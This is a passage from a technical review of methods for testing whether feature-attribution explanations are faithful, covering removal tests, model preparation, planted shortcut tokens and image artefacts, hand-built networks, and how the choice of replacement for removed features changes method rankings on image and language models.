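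The metric is Recursive ROAR without retraining. The scores below are for the smaller RoBERTa model, on the sentiment dataset SST-2 and the question-answering task bAbI-2. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100 means that accuracy immediately fell to the level it has when everything is masked. "Signed" methods record whether a word counted for or against the class, while "absolute" ones record only the size of its effect.

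| Method | SST-2, prepared model | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, prepared model | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Input × gradient, absolute | 23.5 | 18.6 | 92.0 | 48.1 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
| Masking one word at a time, absolute | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
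| Masking one word at a time, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

Signed methods can score above 100 because removing only the words that support a label can push the model towards the opposite one. Beam search looks directly for the masking order that most reduces the model's performance, so its high scores are expected.

The researchers conclude that methods which mask words are the most faithful on these models. In the table, this holds for SST-2, but on bAbI-2 integrated gradients do equally well. They also suggest that preparation makes the explanations themselves more faithful, since it exposes the model to the masks used to compute them. They could not test this directly because the metric is invalid on an unprepared model. Scores are higher than under Recursive ROAR, which is some evidence for the effect, but the two tests use different models,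 and leakage from the masks affects only Recursive ROAR.

### Limiting how much the test removes

A model may still struggle if a test removes far more features than training did. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) therefore fine-tunes a classifier on inputs with up to a share β of the features missing, and never removes more than that share in the test.

Let n be the number of features in the input and s the number that the explanation marks as important. The test removes a random share α of those s features, but never more than βn features. The experimenter chooses α. For a 100-word review with a 40-word explanation, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the test would remove 10 of the 40 words instead of 20. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy, averaged over random selections. A second score is calculated the same way for the features outside the explanation, and for that score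 a smaller loss is better.

The limit also helps an experimenter estimate how long the explanation should be. Once it applies, the test removes the same number of features however long the explanation is. If the explanation grows beyond the features that matter, some of the removed ones will be unimportant, and the score will fall. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the score rises until the explanation includes the whole group of most influential features and eventually declines. Comprehensiveness cannot be used to make this estimate because it tends to favour longer rationales.

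To check the metric, they took explanations that they presumed to be good and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise. A sound metric should rank the six versions from least to most noisy. The table shows the rank correlation between each metric's ranking and this order when the test removes important pixels from images, with signs set so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the reverse. Fidelity is the plain removal test. R-Fidelity removes a random part of the explanation but does not prepare the model.

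| Images and explanation | Fidelity | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity is best or joint best in every row, while the older tests can fail badly. On CIFAR-100, for example, ROAR ranked the noisiest versions of Grad-CAM's maps as the best. But R-Fidelity, which uses the unprepared model, does equally well in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing less of the input. Fine-tuning made a clear difference in the remaining row and on sensor data from boilers, where the correlation for the test that removes the unimportant features rose from 0.53 to 0.86. On two text datasets with a recurrent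 network, nearly every test, including the plain one, scored close to perfect.

Passing this check shows that a metric can detect noise, but choosing between two undamaged explanations is harder. The check also assumes that the original explanation was good.

### Agreement and validity

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, turn preparation into part of the definition of faithfulness. In their account, a faithful attribution has to meet two conditions for a stated set of interventions, such as masking words:

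- Agreement: the attribution predicts how much each intervention will change the output. If the predicted change in a logit is Δ̂ and the observed change is Δ, then |Δ − Δ̂| must not exceed a chosen tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training included interventions of that kind, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Agreement resembles infidelity, but it limits the error of every prediction, not just the average squared error. Validity and agreement can fail separately. SHAP with an arbitrary replacement violates validity if the model never saw that replacement in training. A gradient can violate agreement even on a well-prepared model, because the effect of a tiny change may be a poor predictor of the effect of removing a word.

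Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, Steerling-8B, to meet these conditions. From the start of training, it learns by reconstructing texts with anywhere from none to all of their tokens masked. The researchers prefer this to introducing masks in later fine-tuning because it shapes the model's internal representations as they form. Steerling-8B's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

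The model also passes its predictions through a layer of human-readable concepts, and each logit is the sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder. When an intervention changes those contributions, the predicted effect on the logit matches the actual effect exactly, because both come from the same sum.

Steerling-8B's attribution for an input word is the change in the logit when a mask replaces that word, so it automatically agrees with a test that masks one word at a time. A test that masks sets of words is more demanding, because single-word attributions miss joint effects such as that of the two copies of "superb". Preparing the model makes this test fair, but the attribution can still fail it.

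### Whether preparation changes the model

Preparing the model changes it, and whether this matters depends on when the preparation happens. If a bank trains its lending model on masked applications and then uses that model, the removal test evaluates the model that makes the decisions. If the bank has already refused applicants with an ordinary model, fine-tuning a copy produces a different model from the one it used. F-Fidelity has this problem, since Zheng and colleagues call their fine-tuned classifier a "surrogate model". Hase and colleagues had objected for the same reason to an earlier proposal to train a separate model for evaluation.

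Equal accuracy is weak evidence that two models have similar attributions. Madsen and colleagues cite earlier findings that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can have contradictory attributions for the same input.

Training with random masks can also teach a model to use substitutes for missing features. If the lender whose model relies on postcodes had trained it on incomplete applications, the model would have learned to use income and employment history whenever the postcode was missing. It might still rely on the postcode when the application is complete. Masking the postcode would then barely change the output, so an explanation that correctly named the postcode would have a comprehensiveness close to zero. Measuring sufficiency as well would help, because the postcode alone would be enough to produce the refusal.

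### When only the outputs are available

Customers of a commercial language model cannot freely fine-tune its weights or remove tokens from inside it. MCal needs only logits, so Sridhar and colleagues could try it on GPT-4o-mini, using selected MedQA questions. After calibration, LIME gave more weight to "hematuria" (blood in the urine) in a question about the side effects of a cancer drug. A doctor would expect this, so it is evidence that the explanation is plausible, but the researchers say its faithfulness needs further testing.

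The number of classes also limits the method. A correction for a question with four options needs 4² + 4 = 20 parameters, but one for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would need about 10 billion. For such cases, Sridhar and colleagues suggest simpler corrections that adjust each logit separately. They leave open what to do if a provider returns only text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* mentions telling the model in the prompt that some content may be redacted. This takes almost no effort, but it does not guarantee that the model will treat a gap as missing information.

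### Random masks and the masks that explanations produce

A 20-word review has 184,756 possible masks that hide exactly ten words, and an explanation selects one of them. Training will almost never include that mask, so preparing the model works only if it generalises from the masks it has seen. Explanations also produce unusual masks. They may hide every word of praise in a review or one whole object in a photograph, while random masks usually leave some of the praise and part of each object visible. F-Fidelity limits how many features are removed, but it doesn't control whether they all come from the same place.

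The best evidence that this generalisation works comes from the MaSF results, because the researchers ran that test on masks from each explanation method. The results cover RoBERTa on classification tasks. A few datasets failed the test when every token was masked, which the researchers attribute to the test's limited exposure to such cases.

Another advantage of random masks over masks from real explanations is that their positions contain no information about the class, so the model has no reason to learn to predict the label from which features are missing, as networks can under ROAR. Hase and colleagues tried training on masks from real explanations to a limited extent, for instance only in the last pass through the data. This took a lot of computation, and the explanations kept changing as the model learned. The resulting models sometimes had sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores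 similar to those of ordinary models, so they suspected that this training had prepared the models less well than random masks had.

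## Testing explanations where the right answer is known

Even on a well-prepared model, a removal test scores an explanation without comparing it to a known correct one. Some researchers therefore consider removal scores weak evidence until the explanation methods have passed tests on models whose reasons are known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that removal scores mislead when either of two features is enough for a prediction. They recommend testing new attribution methods against a known answer before relying on them.

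Researchers can obtain a known answer in three main ways. They can set a network's weights by hand, disconnect parts of the input so that those parts cannot affect the output, or plant a cue in the training data and check that the model relies on it.

### Building the network by hand

Researchers who design the data still can't be sure which features a model uses. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trained a network on two images, each with one object in the centre and another near the edge. The network classified both images correctly. Shown the objects separately, it still recognised those from the edge but did no better than chance on those from the centre. Anyone who had assumed that the network used both objects would have marked down a correct explanation for highlighting only the one near the edge.

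They therefore set the weights themselves. Their main network names the most common colour among several coloured patches on a dark background. To recognise a colour, it first needs to recognise a number. For a whole number x, the function

gᵢ(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1)),

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. So ReLU(g₄(x) − g₅(x)) equals 1 only when x is 5. A pixel matches a colour if its red, green and blue values all pass such a check. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour, and these counts are the class scores. Every patch pixel therefore matters equally, and the background does not matter at all. Pixels of other colours count against the predicted one, so the known answer includes signs.

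Let gⱼ be 1 if pixel j matters and 0 otherwise, and let aⱼ be its attribution, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The scores are

precision = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|aⱼ| and recall = Σ|aⱼgⱼ| / Σ|gⱼ|.

Zhang and colleagues combine the two into an F1 score and set the pass mark at 0.5.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) | Passes if signs are ignored, but fails on positive and negative contributions separately |
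| LIME | Fails with one algorithm for dividing the image into regions and passes with another |
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | Fail with black as the replacement and pass with the true background colour |
| Grad-CAM | Passes on positive contributions only, against a blurred version of the answer |

DeepSHAP's failure is serious because its designers meant it to separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed because of a tiny error in the settings. The true background has red, green and blue values of 20, which is hard to tell from black by eye, and on a real photograph nobody knows the correct value.

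Zhang and colleagues also found reason to distrust removal scores. When they made the network react unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, the ranking of methods by insertion score correlated at only 0.02 with the ranking by agreement with the known answer.

Their networks have no attention layers, so they can't represent language models. *Tracr* (2023) partly fills this gap with a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into transformer weights, though the compiler is unlikely ever to produce a full language model.

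### Cutting off part of the input

An older test for heat maps arranges four photographs of different classes in a 2 × 2 grid and measures how much of the attribution for a class falls on its own photograph. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, point out that this test can penalize a correct heat map. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, features of one may raise the network's score for the other, so a heat map that highlights both dogs may be right.

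Their version, DiFull, passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification layer, so the score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. They measure the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph, which is 1 for a perfect map and 0.25 for a uniform one. They also put the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners, to catch methods that highlight anything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

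On VGG11 and ResNet18, gradients, integrated gradients and input × gradient inevitably scored almost perfectly, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well. Because Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole image, it highlighted both copies of the repeated class, even though only one could affect the output.

RISE also did badly, despite having the best deletion and insertion scores in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison. Its attributions are averages of the class score, so a pixel with no effect gets roughly the overall average instead of zero. Adding the same amount to every pixel's attribution does not change the deletion and insertion scores, which depend only on the pixels' ranking, but it would mislead someone who reads the map as showing where the evidence lies.

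DiFull detects only impossible attributions, so the near-perfect gradient scores don't show whether the highlighted pixels within the correct photograph were the right ones.

### Planting a shortcut in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"*, work with ordinary trained models. They invent tokens that never occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1", insert them into copies of real texts, and label each copy according to its tokens. These copies enlarge each dataset by 20%.

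They then make two checks on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. A model trained on the enlarged data should be right almost every time, which would show that it learned the shortcut. In their experiments, these models were always at least 99.7% accurate. A model trained on the original data should do no better than chance, which would show that the other words don't help, and these models scored 50%.

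Suppose the token "#0" makes a film review's label negative and "#1" makes it positive, regardless of the other words. A model trained with these tokens labels all 1,000 test reviews correctly, while one trained without them gets 500 right. The table shows where two explanation methods rank the planted token among the words in four of the reviews.

| Review | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st | 1st |
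| 2 | 1st | 6th |
| 3 | 2nd | 3rd |
| 4 | 1st | 2nd |

If a shortcut has k tokens, precision is the share of a method's top k words that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the reviews. Here k is 1, so method A has a precision of 3/4 and method B has 1/4. The token's average rank is 1.25 for A and 3 for B. B might still look better to a reader if it ranks "superb" first in a positive review.

Comprehensiveness could miss A's advantage, because the model may still predict "negative" without "#0" if the review also calls the film dreadful.

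Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of shortcut: a single token, a token that counts only if a second one is also present, and a pair of tokens whose order decides the label. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older recurrent network, on three datasets. The table gives precision on SST-2 for the three shortcuts in that order. SST-2 texts average 20 tokens, so a random ranking would score less than 0.1.

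| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 |
| Gradient, average | 0.41 / 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.28 / 0.23 / 0.28 |
| Input × gradient | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 |
| LIME | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 |

The first two rows start from the same gradients. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which has to be reduced to a single score. Using the list's length as a vector finds the shortcut in BERT almost every time. Averaging the entries lets positive and negative values cancel out, and usually misses the shortcut.

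Input × gradient fails on BERT even in the easy case where one token decides the label, ranking some other word first in 71% of reviews. It never makes this mistake on the LSTM. Scores near 0.50 in the first row usually mean that the method found only one token of the pair. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the reversal between BERT and the LSTM is too large to dismiss.

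### Planting artefacts in photographs

Zhou and colleagues plant a cue in the images and also randomise the labels, so that a classifier needs the cue to reach high accuracy. They take photographs of two similar bird species and keep each label with probability r, flipping it otherwise. A classifier that uses only the bird then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r), which is 50% when r = 0.5. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, a blur or a change of hue, to every photograph whose new label is "positive". With r = 0.5, a network that classifies 95% of the test photographs correctly must be using the artefact.

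The score is the share of total attribution, ignoring signs, that falls in the area where the artefact can appear. It should be close to 100%. The score uses the same area for photographs without the artefact, because a network can also learn from a watermark's absence.

They trained 100 networks and tested gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70 that were more than 95% accurate. None of the methods consistently scored close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the area covered 40% of the image, where a random map would get 40%. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. For most combinations of method and artefact, the score did not rise clearly during training, even as the network came to depend more on the artefact.

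In a text version of the test, beer reviews were given random labels, and every article was changed to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. The classifier was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. These made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention. Models that extract a rationale mostly found the articles, but when half of each review had articles unrelated to the label, some rationales included those too.

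### Synthetic birds and synthetic tables

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, draw cartoon birds of 50 species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can redraw any bird without a given part, such as its beak, and they include birds with missing parts in the training data so that the network is familiar with such images. To get the known importance of a part, they remove it and record the drop in the class's logit. They then compute the rank correlation between these drops and the explanation's scores, and rescale it so that 0.5 means no correlation and 1 means perfect agreement.

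| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Input × gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

The 0.79 for RISE is the highest of all 24 combinations of network and method that they tested. On ResNet-50, no method in the table does much better than chance at ordering five body parts. The methods were better at finding which parts matter at all. (LIME's overall score of about 0.3 is misleading, because Hesse and colleagues entered zeros for two measures that they could not compute from its yes-or-no maps.)

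*FunnyBirds* gets its known answer from a removal test on a prepared model, so that answer is less independent than one from a hand-built network. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids removal by placing geometric shapes on crowded *Where's Waldo?* scenes and treating the whole shape as the correct explanation. Marking the background can safely be counted as an error, because the background has no relation to the class. But a network might recognise a square by its corners, and a map that correctly marked only the corners would then lose points for leaving out the rest.

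For tabular data, *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) pairs artificial datasets with hand-built networks, each with one behavior that is awkward to explain, much as a unit test checks one behavior of a program. In one network, a feature cancels the effect of another, as when a normal temperature is less reassuring because the patient has taken a fever drug. In another, a feature matters when its value is zero, as a heart rate would. Input × gradient must give such a feature a score of zero because it multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Running the benchmark also revealed a discrepancy in a popular software library's implementation of an attribution method.

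### Tests on language models

*XAI-Units* extends the planted-trigger test to large language models. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) compares a new method for detecting shortcut words in text classifiers with integrated gradients and LIME. The new method is built from the attention heads that respond to shortcuts. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) generates the right answers automatically with a parser that identifies which words belong together grammatically, so this test also depends on the model following the grammar. It finds that explanation quality differs between model families.

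In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP on GPT-2 Small, a small, old language model. They split the activations of one layer into 32,768 features and used SHAP to score each feature's influence on a sentiment prediction. They compared pairs of sentences that differed by a small edit. SHAP found the features behind an inserted sentiment signal with an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but its AUROC for deleted signals was 0.520. Zhou and colleagues had seen the same weakness with missing watermarks.

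### Does the model use only the planted cue?

A trained model may ignore some or all of the planted cue, or use other features as well. Earlier benchmarks had this problem. In Yang and Kim's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), the expected answer depends on objects pasted onto background scenes, but Zhou and colleagues object that a network could classify the scenes without using the objects. Cai and colleagues argue more generally that standard learning theory does not guarantee that a model will use every informative feature. ROAR's check on artificial data has a similar problem, because it establishes what the data contain but not what the model used.

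Random labels work well for photographs because they leave the network nothing else to learn from. Bastings and colleagues also trained their models on ordinary reviews, so the models may well give some weight to "dreadful" in a review containing "#0". Their precision score is still valid in that case, because it requires only that the planted tokens matter *most*. To check this, they repeated the test with tokens that contradicted each text's original label, and the results were very similar.

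### Whose definition of importance?

A known model does not always settle what the correct attributions are. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generate data from the formula

Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ + noise,

where X₂ has an average of 2. For a case with X₂ = 2, a network that has learned the formula gives X₂ a gradient of 1. Input × gradient gives it 2, and integrated gradients starting from the average gives it 0. All three are correct, because the first is a rate and the other two are contributions, compared with zero and with an average case. A benchmark that accepts only one of these numbers will fail methods that work exactly as designed.

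Readers can also infer too much from a correct attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for a broad class of methods that satisfy completeness, a feature can have an attribution of zero even when changing it changes the model's output.

Zhou and colleagues reply that some requirements hold under any definition of importance. LIME and SHAP define importance differently, but an explanation from either would be bad if it highlighted features that the model completely ignores. This argument defends DiFull and the single-token test well, because they require so little. It defends *FunnyBirds* less well, because that test requires a method to reproduce the effects of removing one part at a time. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this treats the parts as if the network processed each one separately.

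### Do the results carry over?

Hand-built networks are also unusual. *AttributionLab*'s colour detector switches off if a single colour value changes by one unit, and few trained networks behave like that. Zhang and colleagues reply that attribution methods are supposed to work on any network of a given type, so one failure refutes that claim, but a pass proves little. Lee and colleagues likewise chose simple cases to show which kind of behaviour makes a method fail.

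This reply justifies using the tests to find faults in explanation methods, but not to choose the best one. With the same data and shortcuts, gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but missed half of the two-token shortcuts on the LSTM. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to do a dry run before explaining the real model, by training similar models that have to use a known feature and checking that their chosen method finds it. A dry run covers only the kinds of cue that the developers think to plant, so a method that finds a watermark may still miss a change of hue.

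## Whether the replacement for removed features decides the ranking

Hand-built networks and planted cues cover only special cases, so researchers still compare explanation methods mainly by running removal tests on ordinary models. These tests are of little use for choosing a method if the replacement for the removed features determines which method ranks highest.

### What each replacement leaves behind

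Ideally, a replacement would carry no information about the missing feature. Ancona and colleagues point out that a replacement also has to be a valid input, so a model processes a placeholder zero the same way as a real one. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of blood sugar, where zero means a fatal condition rather than an unknown value.

Black has the same problem in photographs, because painting black over a black object changes nothing. Blur barely alters areas that were already smooth, and random noise can happen to match the original pixel. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, add that patches from another photograph introduce evidence for that photograph's class. Software can also fill a gap based on its surroundings, but this may restore what the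 experimenter meant to remove. Rong and colleagues tried filling gaps with a generative network and found that it produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing.

In text, deleting a word shifts all the later words and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Replacing it with a mask token keeps the positions, but the token is an unfamiliar input for a model trained without one. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) instead leaves the original token in place and stops every other position from using it. A fourth option is to fill the gap with other words, which may carry evidence of their own. Shilpika and colleagues warn that deletion results depend on this choice and are comparable only when the replacement is the same.

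### Eleven replacements on one network

Picard and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs and computed deletion scores with 11 replacements. Five of these were single colours: zero, a random colour, the average and median of the dataset, and the average of the photograph. Two were kinds of noise, two shuffled the pixels, and two scrambled the image's spatial frequencies.

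The deletion ranking changed a great deal with the replacement, so a researcher could favour a method by choosing the replacement. The insertion ranking was much more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly familiar ones.

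They attribute the stability of insertion rankings to the starting canvas, which is unfamiliar to the network whatever it is made of. The best-scoring methods are those that restore a recognisable image in the fewest steps, and these tend to be the same methods for every canvas. If so, the stability reflects how the network handles unfamiliar images more than which explanation is right. Insertion rankings were less stable on a vision transformer than on the ResNet, while deletion rankings were equally unreliable on both.

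### The linear case

The problem does not require a complicated network. Take a linear model, s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, and replace each feature i in a set S with a value rᵢ. The score falls by

s(x) − s(x∖S) = Σᵢ∈S wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

Removing a feature lowers every later point on the deletion curve, so the earlier it is removed, the more it reduces the area under the curve. The area is therefore smallest when features are removed in descending order of wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which depends on the replacement rᵢ.

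When zeros replace the removed features of a linear model, the best deletion order ranks features by wᵢxᵢ. Input × gradient, occlusion, RISE and integrated gradients starting from zero all produce this order, so they all get the best possible deletion score. The plain gradient is wᵢ, which may produce a different order.

Picard and colleagues contrast this with adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each "removed" feature, which changes the score by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the value of xᵢ. Adding a positive amount to a feature with a positive weight raises the score, so starting with the smallest weight gives the lowest curve. They conclude instead that the gradient's order now gives the best deletion score, because they get the sign wrong.

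A model with two features illustrates the difference this makes. With w = (2, 1), x = (0.1, 1) and b = 0, the full score is 1.2. The noise rows use the noise's average size, 0.5. A lower deletion score is better.

| Replacement | Effect of feature 1 | Effect of feature 2 | Deletion score, feature 1 first | Deletion score, feature 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | −0.2 | −1.0 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
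| Add noise | +1.0 | +0.5 | 2.075 | 1.825 |
| Subtract noise | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.325 | 0.575 |

With zeros, feature 2 should come first. Adding noise gives the same ranking, so the two rankings do not conflict for these numbers under the paper's own definition. They conflict if the noise lowers the score, or if the experimenter ranks features by the size of the change regardless of direction. In either case, feature 1 comes first.

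Even after the correction, the best order depends on the replacement, but under added noise it is the reverse of the gradient's order. If both features equal 1, zeroing puts feature 1 first and added noise puts feature 2 first. The noise in the experiments also differs from the noise in the proof, because it overwrites the pixels instead of being added to them. If this noise is uniform, it lowers a linear model's output by wᵢ(xᵢ − 0.5) on average, which gives a third rule for ordering the features.

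None of these orders is wrong about the model, just as neither ranking of the two investments was wrong. The replacement determines what each feature's contribution is compared with.

### Removing information without making the image strange

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove as much information as possible while keeping the image familiar to the model. They measured information removal by how far the average logits fell. None of the existing replacements did well on both criteria, and those that removed more information also made the image less familiar to the model.

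Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, had described the same trade-off for blur. A slight blur introduces almost no artefacts but removes almost nothing, while a very strong blur turns the image into a nearly constant colour. They chose a radius of 14 pixels because blurring entire photographs at that radius reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

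When the whole image has been replaced, the model should also not favor any class. Picard and colleagues fed such images to the network and found that it still predicted particular classes with confidence for most of the replacements they tried. Whether an image is neutral for a network depends on the network's training, so a grey square that looks empty to a person may not be neutral.

They therefore build the replacement from the model itself. They take an image whose spatial frequencies have the average strength found in the dataset, and adjust the phases (how the frequencies line up) to minimise

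‖h(x′)‖²,

where h(x′) is the list of activations just before the final layer. If these reach zero, only the final layer's constant terms determine the logits. Pixels from this image then replace the removed ones. In their measurements, it removed information more effectively than the older replacements while staying closer to the training data.

This is a reasonable definition of an image that contains nothing for a given model, but it does not settle which ranking to believe. Even if the model's activations are zero when the replacement fills the whole image, the model may not behave sensibly when half the image is still a photograph. Picard and colleagues also concede that the optimisation may not find the true minimum. Because each model gets its own replacement, deletion scores for two models come from different tests.

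### Combining deletion and insertion

Blücher and colleagues looked for a score that depends less on the replacement. They combined five replacements, four patch sizes and two ResNet-50 networks into 40 set-ups, and ran each on 100 ImageNet photographs. In each set-up they removed patches most important first, then repeated the test with the least important first. The second order keeps the top-ranked patches until last, so with the same replacement the area under its curve equals the insertion score.

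The table shows how three explanation methods ranked with two of the replacements. One replacement used pixels from other training photographs, and the other used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to fill the gap with plausible content.

| Place | Other photographs, deletion | Other photographs, insertion | Diffusion, deletion | Diffusion, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Integrated gradients | LRP | LRP | Integrated gradients |
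| 2nd | LRP | Gradient | Gradient | LRP |
| 3rd | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients | Gradient |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two columns and last in the other two. All 40 set-ups compared six attribution methods and a random ranking. Across them, deletion put these seven in 17 different orders and insertion put them in 23.

They trace much of this to the random ranking's own area, R. Suppose a harsh replacement destroys the prediction quickly, so that R is 0.2. A perfect deletion score of 0 is then only 0.2 better than random, while a perfect insertion score of 1 is 0.8 better. With a gentle replacement and an R of 0.7, deletion has 0.7 of room and insertion has 0.3. Each score separates methods well only when it has enough room. Blücher and colleagues add the two gains over random to get the symmetric relevance gain, or SRG:

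SRG = (R − Deletion) + (Insertion − R) = Insertion − Deletion.

R cancels, and the room is always 1. The 40 set-ups then produced only seven rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring and low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score between set-ups was also lower, at 0.0005 compared with 0.0110 for deletion and 0.0128 for insertion.

Picard and colleagues replied by testing SRG with 12 attribution methods and 10 replacements, and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They suggest that the results differ because Blücher and colleagues had not included replacements that remove a lot of information. That explanation is not entirely convincing, because one replacement Blücher and colleagues did use, pixels from other photographs, made the network's confidence fall steeply. Other differences between the studies may matter as much. Picard and colleagues tested twice as many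 methods, so more pairs can change places. They also define their curves on logits, which can exceed 1, so the argument about room does not apply.

SRG can't fully remove the replacement's effect on the ranking, as the linear model shows. For any additive model, deletion and insertion add up to a constant, so SRG ranks explanations exactly as deletion does. Changing the replacement from zeros to subtracted noise would therefore still move feature 1 from last place to first. SRG corrects for how strongly a replacement affects the model overall, but not for which features it affects most.

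*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based* (2024) nonetheless used SRG to compare explanation methods on three networks, partly because the one-sided scores rank methods inconsistently. The study replaced pixels only with the average colour. If Picard and colleagues are right, it needed a second replacement.

### Is a gentle replacement a good one?

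Blücher and colleagues treat a high R as a sign of a reliable replacement, because it means the model still recognises the photograph after random patches are removed. The diffusion model scored highest. Its results were also close to those from leaving patches out of a vision transformer entirely, which avoids artificial pixels and the missingness bias they can cause.

Picard and colleagues consider the same behaviour a danger. They imagine a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct explanation ranks the snow first, so the experimenter removes it, but the diffusion model paints snow back in. The prediction hardly changes, and the correct explanation gets a poor deletion score. R alone cannot resolve the disagreement, because it rises both when a replacement causes fewer artefacts and when it restores the removed evidence.

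R also depends on the network. One of the two ResNet-50s had been trained on heavily altered images and stayed confident even when grey patches covered much of a photograph, while the other lost confidence quickly. A replacement that suits one network may therefore be wrong for another with the same architecture.

### When the explanation uses the same replacement

Some attribution methods need a replacement for removed features to compute their scores, and they do better when the test uses the same one. Blücher and colleagues tested this on Shapley values for groups of pixels. When the test filled gaps from the surrounding pixels, Shapley values computed in the same way had an SRG of 0.47, while those computed with the average colour had 0.40. LRP had 0.35. The mismatch lowered the SRG by 0.07, but Shapley values still ranked first, so the replacement does not decide every comparison. It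 matters most between methods whose scores are already close.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes a similar advantage in text. Value Zeroing scores features by setting them to zero and measuring the effect on the prediction, so in theory no other method should beat it in a test that zeroes features and records the change in probability. Strictly, this holds only when the test removes one feature at a time.

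### Deletion and infill in language models

ICE (Intervention-Consistent Explanation), a test published in March 2026, compares two ways of handling removed tokens, deletion and retrieval infill, on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Retrieval infill replaces the removed tokens with others from the same dataset, excluding a list of words that might reveal the label.

ICE takes the words that an explanation ranks highest, usually 20% of the text, and draws 50 random sets of the same size. It applies the same replacement to all of them and reports a win rate, the share of random sets that the explanation beats. In a 20-word review, ICE compares the explanation's four words with 50 random sets of four. Beating 43 of them gives a win rate of 86%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

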